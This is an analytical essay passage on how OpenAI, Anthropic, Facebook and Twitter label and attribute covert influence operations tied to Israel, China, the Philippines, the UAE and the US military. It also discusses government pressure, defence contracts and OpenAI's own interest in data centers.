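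It is less clear how much of STOIC's work the ministry paid for. The Times described a campaign aimed at American lawmakers and the American public. One of the campaign's fake news sites, Non-Agenda, matches a domain on OpenAI's list, so the campaign overlapped with the operation OpenAI disrupted. But STOIC's accounts also praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, attacked India's ruling party and seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana. These activities have little to do with a ministry for Jews abroad. Even with the documents in hand, OpenAI would have been wrong to call everything it found an Israeli government operation.

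Neither company seems to have added the ministry to its account. Meta did not immediately comment on the press reports, according to Daily Sabah. When OpenAI mentioned the case again in October 2024, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it shuts down multiple campaigns using its systems for cybercrime* (2024) still described the actor as an Israeli commercial company.

OpenAI has since republished the case study on its own page, *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), under the new title "Israel-linked influence activity". The text still names only STOIC. The new title omits "for-hire", and a new summary calls the operation previously unreported, although the case study below it cites research on the network from February and March 2024. STOIC did run the accounts, so the original report needs an update rather than a correction. But readers of the new page learn of a link to Israel and not that a ministry may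 have paid for the operation.

### "High Five" and the president's agenda

OpenAI treated the Philippine marketing firm Comm&Sense much as it had treated STOIC. Its June 2025 case study was subtitled "Philippines-origin ChatGPT accounts" and linked the activity to the firm by name. This time, the firm's sales pitches for its pro-Marcos channels gave OpenAI some evidence about a client. OpenAI thought the pitches were "likely for its presumed current client and any future ones", but it did not guess who the client was. The firm did not answer a request for comment from the Philippine Daily Inquirer before the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*.

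OpenAI was right not to guess who the firm was working for. A firm that promotes a president may be working for his office, his party or a rich supporter, or it may be advertising itself to all of them. The users also asked for ordinary marketing copy, which suggested to OpenAI that the firm had several clients.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows the same caution about BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a firm in Istanbul. The firm sold a platform that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and targeted voters in Malaysia. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. It also found that the operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but it found no evidence that they got one. It named the firm and did not accuse the Malaysian government. In both cases, a sitting leader benefited,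 but the publisher did not treat that as proof that his government had paid.

### A private company under a "PRC-linked" title

In June 2026, OpenAI put "PRC-linked" in the title of its report on two clusters of accounts, using the initials of the People's Republic of China, the official name of the Chinese state. In the report, it called each cluster a "PRC-origin network" and wrote that the accounts "likely originated in China". A reader who sees only the title will probably think of the government, although the wording in the report is more cautious.

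The text on "Data Center Bandwagon" gives some support to that reading, since the private company that OpenAI thought was behind the operation probably worked for provincial governments. OpenAI did not name the company or claim that the provincial governments had ordered the comments about American electricity prices. It would be odd for a Chinese province to pay for those comments. An official would much more plausibly have paid for the same accounts' attempt to harass the dissident Li Ying.

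OpenAI connected the company to the state more generally by writing that the activity "appears consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports Party-state priorities". This argument is based on how the Chinese market works. It may well be correct, but it is not evidence about this contract.

The evidence for "Tech and Tariffs" is weaker. Its users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and incidents involving the police, using language that OpenAI associated with China's public security system. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and asked for content that would benefit the PRC. OpenAI concluded that the operators were likely supporting activities aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution they belonged to. The users also wanted help designing systems to monitor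 social media, which either police officers or a company bidding for a police contract might request.

### Anthropic's influence for hire

Candid.Technology reported that at least four campaigns had used the commercial service Anthropic exposed in 2025, and that the service's fake accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. Anthropic did not name the operator or a state. It said only that the activity was consistent with state-sponsored campaigns.

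In its September 2026 report, Anthropic named more of the parties. The report covers nine influence cases, and the countries are much more varied than that first report suggested. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their politics varied by audience.

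Anthropic thought that one or more customers might have a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). It pointed to 318 articles that mostly took the Congolese government's side, and to the many fake personas tied to the DRC among the early followers of the network's X accounts. But those articles are less than 4% of the total. Anthropic also wrote that it could not confirm who had commissioned them and had found no evidence that any government directed the work.

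In another case in the same report, Anthropic did name a government, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which is friendly to the United States. The heading began "Disrupting a UAE-directed influence operation", and the section described a campaign that used about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE.

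Anthropic linked the operation to Emirati officials "with high confidence". An instruction file that the operator reused in hundreds of sessions named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. Readers can't inspect that file, but the French case lacked this kind of evidence. In this report, the labels follow the evidence about the client fairly closely.

### The cases side by side

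| Case | Headline | Label for the actor | Published evidence about the client | Confidence wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC on ChatGPT, May 2024 | "For-hire Israeli threat actor" | STOIC, a political campaign firm | None | Stated as fact |
| STOIC on Facebook and Instagram, May 2024 | "Israel" | STOIC, a political marketing firm | None | "Links to" |
| Influence for hire, 2025 | No state | Unnamed commercial service | Resemblance to state campaigns | "Consistent with" |
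| High Five, June 2025 | "Philippines-origin" | Comm&Sense, a marketing firm | Sales pitches about the president's agenda | "Connected to" the firm, client only "presumed" |
| Data Center Bandwagon, June 2026 | "PRC-linked" | Unnamed private Chinese company | Work reports suggesting provincial government clients | "Likely" |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | "PRC-linked" | Unknown institution | Public security vocabulary | "Likely", affiliation not established |

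OpenAI had some freedom in choosing its headlines, because it could have labeled each operation the way it labeled the other without making either report false. If it had described "Data Center Bandwagon" as it described STOIC, the report would have been about a commercial company in China. If it had described STOIC in the style of June 2026, it would have used the label "Israel-linked", as the newer page does.

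### How much the evidence explains

The best explanation other than bias is that operators revealed different things to the companies. The Chinese users had ChatGPT edit their work reports, and the Philippine users had it write their sales pitches. According to OpenAI, STOIC's users asked for articles, comments, fake biographies and research on people in Israel, none of which would necessarily identify a client. OpenAI could therefore see signs of government clients in China, could only presume a client in the Philippines, and may have seen no sign of one in Israel.

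In a case from Ghana that fits this explanation, the label became more specific because a second company had more evidence. OpenAI reported an election network there in February 2025 and passed information about part of it to Meta. According to its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, Meta then found links to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana.

The companies have also been cautious about attributing operations to the states they name most often. "Sneer Review" describes a user who told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI wrote that it could not verify this and headed the case "Likely China-origin activity". Franklin and colleagues described a network that criticised Moldova's moves towards the European Union, posted partly in Russian and hid behind servers in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Meta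 listed the network under "Unknown origin" rather than attributing it to Russia.

A change in house style may explain some of the rest. In June 2025, OpenAI used "China-linked" for hackers whom others had publicly attributed to the Chinese state, and "China-origin" for influence operations. By February 2026, it was calling the "Fish Food" accounts "a content farm linked to Russia", and its newer titles use "linked" for both Israel and the PRC. The newer page on the Philippine case, *Operation "High Five"* (2025), is titled "Philippines political comments", perhaps because both the operators and their audience were Filipino. If "linked" has become OpenAI's general word for a foreign operation, its use in June 2026 does not single out China, although readers learn less from it than from the older wording.

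These explanations leave several things unaccounted for, starting with the June 2026 title. It covers "Tech and Tariffs", for which OpenAI had identified neither an institution nor a client. "Sneer Review" got the weaker label, although the evidence for a state connection was about as good. Besides the claim about the Propaganda Department, its users had drafted an essay for members of the public security organs. Both cases are Chinese and they are a year apart, so the difference points more to looser wording than to bias between countries. Still, looser wording does more damage when it suggests that a government is responsible.

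OpenAI also named the Israeli and Philippine firms but not the Chinese one. Its doubt about the Chinese firm is a good reason, because naming a company on the basis of "likely" may harm an innocent business. But in February 2025, OpenAI similarly attributed articles planted in Latin American newspapers to "a Chinese actor", although some of the bylines credited a Chinese company. When a report gives only a firm's nationality, readers tend to blame the state, and the firm avoids the ban notices and awkward questions that STOIC and Comm&Sense faced.

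Background knowledge is another source of uneven treatment. OpenAI used a general account of China's commercial ecosystem to link a private company more closely to the state. It gave no such account of Israel, although Haaretz had reported in January 2024 that the Israeli government had bought technology for online influence campaigns. Investigators can reasonably use such background, but they should say how much of the label is based on evidence from the case and how much on the country's reputation.

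Anthropic came closer to doing this in a 2026 surveillance case. It described an operation against Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, explaining that the targets and the material the operator collected matched the priorities of Chinese state security. It then assessed "with low confidence" that the operator was a contractor rather than a state body, so readers can see which part of the label is uncertain.

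One weakness of the explanation from visible documents is that clients can influence what becomes visible. If Haaretz was right, the Israeli ministry used a private organisation to avoid exposure. A publisher that names a sponsor only when the contractor is careless with its paperwork will treat two equally responsible governments differently, even if it favours neither. It will attribute the more careful government's operation to "a commercial company". The publisher can reduce this problem by stating that it does not know who paid, rather than leaving the client out.

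None of this explains why OpenAI did not update the STOIC case. In May 2024, it had no published evidence about the client to cite, but a week later it could have cited the Times. OpenAI had already used outside sources in the same report, citing Meta's attribution of "Spamouflage" and an FBI complaint that traced some of that operation's activity to China's Ministry of Public Security. A newspaper's anonymous sources are weaker evidence than an FBI complaint, and OpenAI might have thought them too weak to repeat as fact. It could still have added a sentence to the republished page saying that the Times had named an Israeli ministry as the client and that the ministry denied it.

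## Pressure from home and allied governments

OpenAI may have said nothing about the Israeli ministry simply because nobody updated a web page. Journalists have found more troubling reasons for silence at Facebook and Twitter. The US military asked Facebook to leave fake accounts up and got Twitter to exempt others from its spam filters, and Facebook's staff in India delayed action against an Indian army network because they feared arrest. AI companies now depend on the US government in some of the same ways, but dependence alone doesn't show that any of them has changed a threat report.

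### Facebook and the Pentagon

In spring 2020, the US military began a covert campaign in the Philippines against Chinese medical aid. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (June 2024), soldiers and contractors based in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos and told people not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or vaccines. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version, playing on Muslims' fears that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. Facebook noticed the fake accounts within months.

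| When | What happened | Who described it to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | Facebook tells the Pentagon that its staff easily spotted the accounts, which break its rules on fake identities and Covid misinformation | Three former US officials and one other person |
| Summer 2020 | The military says many of the accounts serve counterterrorism and asks Facebook not to take them down | Two people familiar with the exchange |
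| After the request | The military promises to stop its Covid propaganda, and some accounts stay up | Not specified |
| Early 2021 | The messages continue, and Facebook complains to President Biden's National Security Council | A senior administration official, among others |
| Spring 2021 | The council orders the military to stop all anti-vaccine messages | A former senior military officer |
| April to summer 2021 | Some anti-vaccine posts continue through April, and other deceptive Covid messages into the summer | Reuters' own findings |

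The campaign almost certainly existed. Reuters interviewed more than two dozen people and examined posts and technical data, and a senior defence official acknowledged to it that the military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine. Task & Purpose reported that the Defense Department stood by the campaign after the story came out. The evidence that the military asked Facebook to leave the accounts up is weaker because it comes from two people Reuters did not name. Reuters also could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them.

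In *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*, published in The Washington Post in September 2022, Nakashima reported Facebook's warnings about the US military's covert accounts. David Agranovich, who led Facebook's work against influence operations, spoke in 2020 to Christopher Miller, a senior Pentagon official. One person summarised his point as "Guys, you got caught. That's a problem." His concern was that if Facebook could find the accounts, America's adversaries could too. This is an odd concern for an enforcer, because it treats the military's poor disguise as part of the problem. In 2021, Agranovich told the White House and the Pentagon more bluntly that the accounts broke Facebook's rules and that the company would enforce them.

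The two news reports differ on what the accounts were for. Officials told Nakashima that personas Facebook disabled in 2020 had spread truthful information about the virus's origin in China, and a draft Pentagon review blamed any falsehoods on poor supervision of contractors and weak training. Reuters later found that senior officers had wanted the attack on Chinese vaccines and had overridden objections from at least six senior diplomats. One officer said they were looking at how to "drag China through the mud." The Reuters account is better supported, so officials' first account to the press seems to have left out the most serious part, the intentional attack on Chinese vaccines.

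Facebook also told the public less about its home government than about an ally. In December 2020, a few months after its private warning to the Pentagon, it publicly linked a network in Africa to people in the French military. It did not publicly link the American accounts to the US military until November 2022. It may still have lacked enough proof to do so in 2020, but that explanation is weaker for 2021, when, according to one official, Agranovich was telling the Pentagon, "We know what DOD is doing."

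### Twitter and US Central Command

The evidence about Twitter comes from the company's own emails. After buying the company in 2022, Elon Musk opened some of its records to selected writers. Lee Fang used them for *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, which The Intercept published that December. The article describes a message of 26 July 2017 in which a CENTCOM official sent Twitter a list of 52 accounts and asked it to "whitelist" them. Twitter employees tagged the accounts the same day. The tag gave them the privileges of verified accounts, including protection from the software that flags spam and abuse, without the visible badge.

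The request had an innocent explanation, since the accounts often engaged with extremists and kept triggering filters that Twitter had built partly against Islamic State. The official also promised that every account would disclose that it belonged to the US government, but several later deleted that disclosure and posed as ordinary users. One called itself an unbiased source of information for Iraqis and Arabs and displayed a face that was probably computer-generated. A former employee who had worked on the exemption told Fang that this was not what the military had presented to Twitter.

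In May 2020, a Twitter vice-president sent a Pentagon lawyer a list of additional accounts Twitter had discovered that might break its rules. Pentagon lawyers invited Twitter and Facebook to classified briefings, and Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, wrote that the department refused to discuss further details anywhere else. One of Twitter's lawyers suspected that the Pentagon might classify the activity retroactively to avoid embarrassment. This kind of secrecy can prevent publication without any order to the company, because employees generally can't repeat what they learn about an operation in a classified briefing.

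Many of the accounts stayed up for at least another year, and Twitter suspended a large number of them in May 2022. But in 2020 it had announced that it was removing almost 1,000 accounts associated with Thailand's military. Thailand is also an American ally, so Twitter seems to have given special treatment to its home government rather than to friendly governments in general. DiResta and Perrino (2022) support this reading in *U.S. Influence Operations*. Their teams at Stanford and Graphika had spent four years analysing suspended networks, and the 2022 data was the first they had seen that Twitter traced to the United States and Great Britain.

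The emails show that Twitter exempted the accounts and later knew that some were deceptive, but not what happened in the briefings or whether the Pentagon asked Twitter to keep the covert accounts running after 2020. Fang had only three days to request searches, and an attorney ran them, so the results may have been incomplete.

### The Indian army's Chinar Corps

In late 2020, Facebook's investigators in the United States found hundreds of fake accounts posing as residents of Kashmir and praising the Indian army. Location data linked some of them to an army building. The accounts also repeatedly tagged the official page of the Chinar Corps, the army's main force in the Kashmir Valley. Joseph Menn and Gerry Shih reported this in The Washington Post in September 2023, in an article reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the newspaper's India coverage. One employee told them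 the breach of Facebook's rules was "open-and-shut".

Facebook took no action for a year. Executives in New Delhi warned against antagonising a sovereign government, asked to consult local lawyers and said they could face charges of treason. They had reason to worry, because in 2021 Indian officials sent police to the home of Twitter's head in India during a dispute over tweets by protesting farmers. Two former Facebook executives believed their colleagues' fears were genuine, though the authorities never took legal action against them.

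The delay harmed Kashmiri journalists. Accounts in the parallel network on Twitter published their personal details and called them traitors. Qazi Shibli, who edited one of the targeted publications, told Menn and Shih that many of his staff left and his sources stopped giving him information.

Facebook's American investigators tried to bypass their colleagues by passing the findings to Twitter, hoping it would act first and share the political risk. Twitter replied that it had technical problems. Former employees gave two other reasons: the company had promised Wall Street rapid user growth, which it could achieve only with India, and its lawyers had warned that local staff might face sedition charges.

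Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, finally sided with the investigators, and the company removed the accounts on 28 January 2022. But the India executives asked the company not to disclose the removal, arguing that embarrassing the army would make legal action more likely. Clegg and the chief legal officer agreed. At their direction, Facebook changed its policy to disclose takedowns unless disclosure endangered employees. Its next quarterly threat report covered networks that targeted users in Iran, Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and the Philippines, and did not mention India.

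Facebook had location data pointing to an army building but published nothing, so the public got its first detailed account from researchers with much weaker evidence. Twitter removed its part of the network in March 2022 and gave the data to researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied 1,198 accounts, according to Kashmir Times' *How Army’s Chinar Corps Ran Fake Accounts in Kashmir*. Its researchers noticed that the content fitted the Chinar Corps' aims and that the unit's official account was the seventh most mentioned or retweeted in the network. The Wire reported that they did not attribute the network to anyone because they lacked credible evidence.

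Most of what is known about the internal dispute comes from anonymous current and former employees, but four of them confirmed it and Facebook did not contest their account. The new exception is defensible, since no threat report justifies an employee's imprisonment. But its effect is uneven because it protects governments that can arrest a company's staff, and American companies have few employees whom Russia or Iran could arrest.

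### How pressure changes what gets published

Menn and Shih do not describe any request from the Indian government before the takedown. The police visits to Twitter were enough to make Facebook's staff cautious. The Pentagon, by contrast, reportedly asked Facebook directly, and employees can refuse, record or leak a direct request.

Pressure can also work before investigators have found anything. While the Indian case was stuck, Facebook's propaganda investigators worked on less controversial subjects. Brian Fishman, who led the company's work against extremist groups until 2021, told Menn and Shih that if you expect political trouble, you "might spend your time investigating in Azerbaijan or somewhere else". In the earlier formula for named cases, this lowers the share of a government's operations that a company detects. If the company never opens an investigation, it has no report to suppress,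 so even a complete set of its withheld drafts would not reveal the problem to an outsider.

Market access adds to this pressure. Most American platforms are banned in Russia and China or earn little there, so a company loses almost nothing by exposing those governments. India, by contrast, has had more Facebook users than the United States has people. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Iran, but it counts India among its largest markets and announced in 2025 that it would open an office in New Delhi. OpenAI's influence reports include no operation originating in India. OpenAI may not have found one, and there is no evidence that it left one out for commercial reasons.

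### Defence contracts and "all lawful purposes"

A social media platform that hosted the Pentagon's fake accounts could still treat the Pentagon as just another user, but an AI company may also have it as a customer. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those contracts raise the separate questions of whether the military may use the models for covert influence work and whether a company would expose a customer that did.

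Anthropic's rules were fairly clear at first. Its 2024 *Expanding access to Claude for government* described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including identifying covert influence campaigns. The company still prohibited these agencies from using Claude for disinformation campaigns.

Anthropic's position has since become less clear. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to widen its exceptions in four ways, one of which would let customers like the Defense Department conduct cyber operations. In February 2026, during a public dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic (2026) said that it supported all lawful national security uses except the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, that statement is incompatible with a ban on disinformation campaigns. But Anthropic was explaining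 where negotiations had broken down and may not have been listing every rule in its contracts.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon that month. The central clause, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026; the title uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), lets the department use the AI system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI set limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but the published text does not mention influence operations. The Decoder criticised the phrase "all lawful purposes" for leaving "plenty of wiggle room".

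American law leaves the military considerable room for covert influence. In late 2019, Congress affirmed in a provision known as Section 1631 that the military may carry out clandestine psychological operations. If an American officer used 100 fake Filipino accounts to argue about vaccines, OpenAI's public rules would treat this as a covert influence operation, yet American law might allow it. A March 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon excluded the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, but the people behind a similar military campaign in 2020 worked for a psychological operations centre and CENTCOM. The amendment would probably not have covered either.

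As safeguards, OpenAI controls the safety software around its models, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. It could also configure its models to refuse requests for influence work, even if the contract allows them. The Pentagon has also tightened its rules. A senior defence official told Reuters that commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and that the policy restricts messages aimed at broad populations. Although the published terms do not forbid influence work, they are not evidence that the military uses OpenAI's models for it.

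The contract could still affect threat reporting. If the unit in Tampa used OpenAI's classified service to write its posts, cleared employees might notice, but they could not take the prompts to Ben Nimmo's team for publication. If an officer carelessly used an ordinary ChatGPT account instead, Nimmo's team could investigate it like any other, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to publicly accuse a customer. The company has not said what it would do in either situation.

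The military may also have less need for fake personas than it did in 2020. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) examined seven news sites linked to the Pentagon that seemed to reach readers mainly through paid advertising. Posts by the sites' main X accounts drew a combined 67 million views. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that Reuters tied to the anti-vaccine campaign, was running Google ads for all seven. DiResta points out that this doesn't prove who commissions the articles, but it suggests that this kind of influence work continues. The contractor won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to keep providing clandestine influence services.

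These sites are hard to judge by a rule based on deception. At least two disclose US government funding but not the military's involvement, and their social media profiles omit both. OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute partly because the institute hid who was behind it. Reasonable investigators could disagree about whether the Pentagon-linked sites are deceptive under such a rule. If the military now buys advertisements instead of posing as Filipinos, as it once did, an AI company may report fewer covert American operations because there are fewer to find.

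### The government's actions against Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. As quoted by Built In, Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This went far beyond cancelling a contract because it threatened Anthropic's business with other companies.

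On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that such steps amount to licensing in practice, although the executive order behind the new framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

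The June action is strong evidence that the government has leverage, because a company that has lost its best products for 19 days has good reason to avoid provoking the government again. But it doesn't show that the government used that leverage on threat reports. The February dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and nothing in the public record connects either action to an investigation of influence operations.

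Anthropic's later conduct gives some reason to doubt that it became timid. In a September 2026 report, less than three months after the U.S. government had let it restore the models, Anthropic accused officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, of directing an influence operation. The company was evidently still willing to embarrass a friendly government, though the report does not show how Anthropic would treat an American operation.

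The influence cases OpenAI has reported since its Pentagon agreement are less varied in origin. All five in its reports from June to October 2026 came from China, Russia or Iran. This is weak evidence that the agreement affected OpenAI's reporting, because five cases are too few to show a change and cases from other countries had already become rarer before OpenAI signed.

### Closed offices and government tips

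Governments can influence threat reports by supplying leads as well as by applying pressure. In 2020, Facebook found a small network tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency after a tip from the FBI. A company that follows such tips may do everything else correctly and still publish a biased list of operations, because the FBI is unlikely to send it leads about operations run by the Pentagon.

Governments can also stop sharing tips. In July 2023, a federal judge in a lawsuit over alleged censorship restricted contact between officials and social media companies. Meta wrote in its threat report for that year's third quarter that the federal government had not shared information about foreign election interference since July.

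In 2025, the Trump administration closed or cut several offices that worked on foreign influence operations. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which had tracked foreign propaganda, and accused it of helping to silence Americans. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

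With fewer official leads after these closures, companies might expose fewer Russian and Chinese operations, and readers lose a second opinion on published cases. But when a company relies less on its home government for leads, that government's choice of which operations to flag also has less influence on the company's reports. OpenAI's published cases show little sign of dependence on the US government, and Meta supplied the leads for the two cases known to have begun with outside leads.

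OpenAI continued to publish on Russia, China and Iran while the administration's closures cut back the government's own work on foreign influence. This is evidence against the simple theory that AI companies report whatever the White House wants, though OpenAI may have had commercial or political reasons of its own to continue.

### Has a government changed an AI company's threat report?

No case of a government stopping, delaying or rewriting an AI company's threat report appears to have become public. AI companies share findings with the authorities, sometimes before publication, but this does not mean they let officials edit the reports.

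The Indian case shows how one could prove that government pressure changed a company's reporting. The police visits to Twitter were evidence only that the government had leverage. The evidence that fear of the government had changed Facebook's reporting was the year's delay, the executives' request for silence, the rewritten disclosure policy and the missing entry in the next threat report. The public has plenty of evidence that governments have leverage over AI companies, including contracts, export controls and a threatened blacklisting, but none that this leverage has changed the companies' reporting.

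This absence offers limited reassurance, because such cases take a long time to surface. The press reported Facebook's warnings to the Pentagon about two years after they began, and the vaccine messages after four. The Indian dispute took roughly two and a half years to become public, and Twitter's exemption took more than five. Even if a government had interfered with OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, a delay as long as Twitter's would keep the interference hidden until late 2029.

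Some invented numbers show how little the silence should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a government has interfered with at least one AI threat report, and a one in four chance that such interference would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7) = 0.24.

The Facebook and Twitter cases became public because employees talked, officials leaked and a new owner disclosed internal company emails. AI companies' investigations teams are small, and some of the companies' work for the Pentagon is classified, so a similar case at one of them could take longer to become public.

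## The publisher's own interests

A threat report can serve the company that publishes it even when no government has applied pressure. OpenAI's June 2026 report exposed Chinese accounts that criticised American data centers, which OpenAI was trying to build, and a related network that spread false claims about ChatGPT. The findings are fairly well supported, but OpenAI presented data centers as a national cause without mentioning its own stake in them. Politicians then used the report against local opponents of data centers, whom the report had not accused of anything.

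### What the June 2026 report found

The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans worried about their electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future, and drew on a real story in a regional newspaper. They posted the results on X with links to genuine news articles. The deception was mainly about who they were. Their complaint had some basis, since Bloomberg had found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centers, as TechSpot pointed out.

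The same users also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States. They had ChatGPT draft messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. One of the users' work reports laid out plans for Facebook, including believable everyday personas, paid advertising and backup accounts. These plans were much more ambitious than anything the operation is known to have achieved.

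In "Tech and Tariffs", the users wanted cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Some of their Chinese-language comments repeated antisemitic claims.

The attack on OpenAI came from X accounts that started complaining in late 2025 that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to connect them to the tariff campaign through their public behaviour. The accounts repeatedly shared the tariff accounts' posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence that both groups belonged to the same network, which OpenAI called only "likely".

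OpenAI called the claims of stolen data "entirely false" but did not explain how it had checked. It was probably right, because the claims came from new accounts with few followers and near-identical stories. But OpenAI was the only company that could check the claims, and it had the most reason to deny them.

In the half of the report about tariffs, OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. The half about data centers has no impact section. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the campaigns 1 and 2, which would make sense if the data center posts appeared on several platforms. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of "meaningful breakout".

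The missing section matters because OpenAI also published the data center case on a separate page, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Someone who reads only that page will learn that Chinese operators campaigned against American data centers, but not that hardly anyone noticed.

### A national cause and a private stake

OpenAI was careful to acknowledge genuine opposition to data centers. It called the debate "legitimate" and noted existing concerns about energy prices. Ben Nimmo told reporters that the debate "existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign of the operation succeeding. He also called the views on both sides reasonable and said many people held them sincerely, according to CyberScoop.

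OpenAI took a side in other parts of the report. It called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and of economic growth, and connected it to a "democratic AI ecosystem". It also warned that the operators' themes could make people distrust technology companies and help Beijing gain an advantage in AI. OpenAI could have exposed the accounts without making these claims. An Ohio resident who doesn't want a data center next door might reject all of them and still object to accounts posing as Americans.

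OpenAI had a great deal at stake. In Saline Township, Michigan, the planning commission and the township board both voted against a data center for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project with Oracle and others. Fortune (2026) reported that construction started anyway after the township settled a lawsuit. Six weeks after the threat report, many residents of Effingham County, Georgia, were surprised to learn of a $20 billion OpenAI project there, according to The Current GA (2026). In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "people hate data centers" (Osmonbekov, 2026).

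The threat report does not mention OpenAI's own data centers. CyberScoop wrote that the company was "not a neutral party" on the subject, and OpenAI should have said so in the report.

### Why publish a campaign with no audience?

OpenAI answered that the operation revealed what Chinese operators were trying to do, even though it failed. It compared the case with a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths over a planned plant in Texas, and later attacked two other mining companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that the campaign was meant to damage competitors of China's dominant rare earths industry. OpenAI argued that it had become a similar target because China's plans gave AI the same kind of priority.

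The comparison makes the motive plausible. OpenAI also pointed out that the attack on ChatGPT coincided with new American tariffs and a Communist Party meeting that promoted AI, but timing is weak evidence of who ordered an attack. Outside investigators had identified the motive in the rare earths case, whereas in 2026 OpenAI, the alleged victim, identified it.

Other ratings show whether OpenAI made an exception by publishing such a small operation:

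| Case | Breakout rating | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035 (returning), June 2025 | 1 | Nine other cases |
| VAGue Focus, June 2025 | Low end of 2, public part only | Nine other cases |
| Stop News (returning), October 2025 | 2 | A collection of cases |
| Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | 1 | Data Center Bandwagon |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Lower end of 3 | Nothing else |
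| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Dark Clark |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | 5, for one scheme | Bogus Bylines |

OpenAI has reported on unsuccessful operations before, including some with no bearing on its business, so the decision to publish looks consistent with its practice. The narrow format was not special treatment either, because OpenAI used it again for the Russian and Iranian cases that followed.

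OpenAI was less consistent about why a case mattered. In August, it also admitted that the Burke Institute had reached a fairly small audience, but said the case mattered because the operators had built such an elaborate false institution. In June, the case mattered largely because of whom the operators had attacked. If the same Chinese company had posted equally unpopular cartoons about American railways, OpenAI might have given them two pages in a longer collection. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because it has not stated its threshold for publication.

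Withholding the case because it looked self-serving would not have been neutral either, since OpenAI's interests would still have determined what the public learned. The information is also useful to opponents of data centers, who have good reason to want to know which of their online supporters are fake.

### How others used the report

The idea that China was behind the opposition was already popular. In May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and left-wing nonprofits were campaigning against American AI. On 4 June, House Republicans claimed "strong evidence" of Chinese-linked influence (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*). The next day, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups blamed China but admitted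 they couldn't say how many of the posts came from there.

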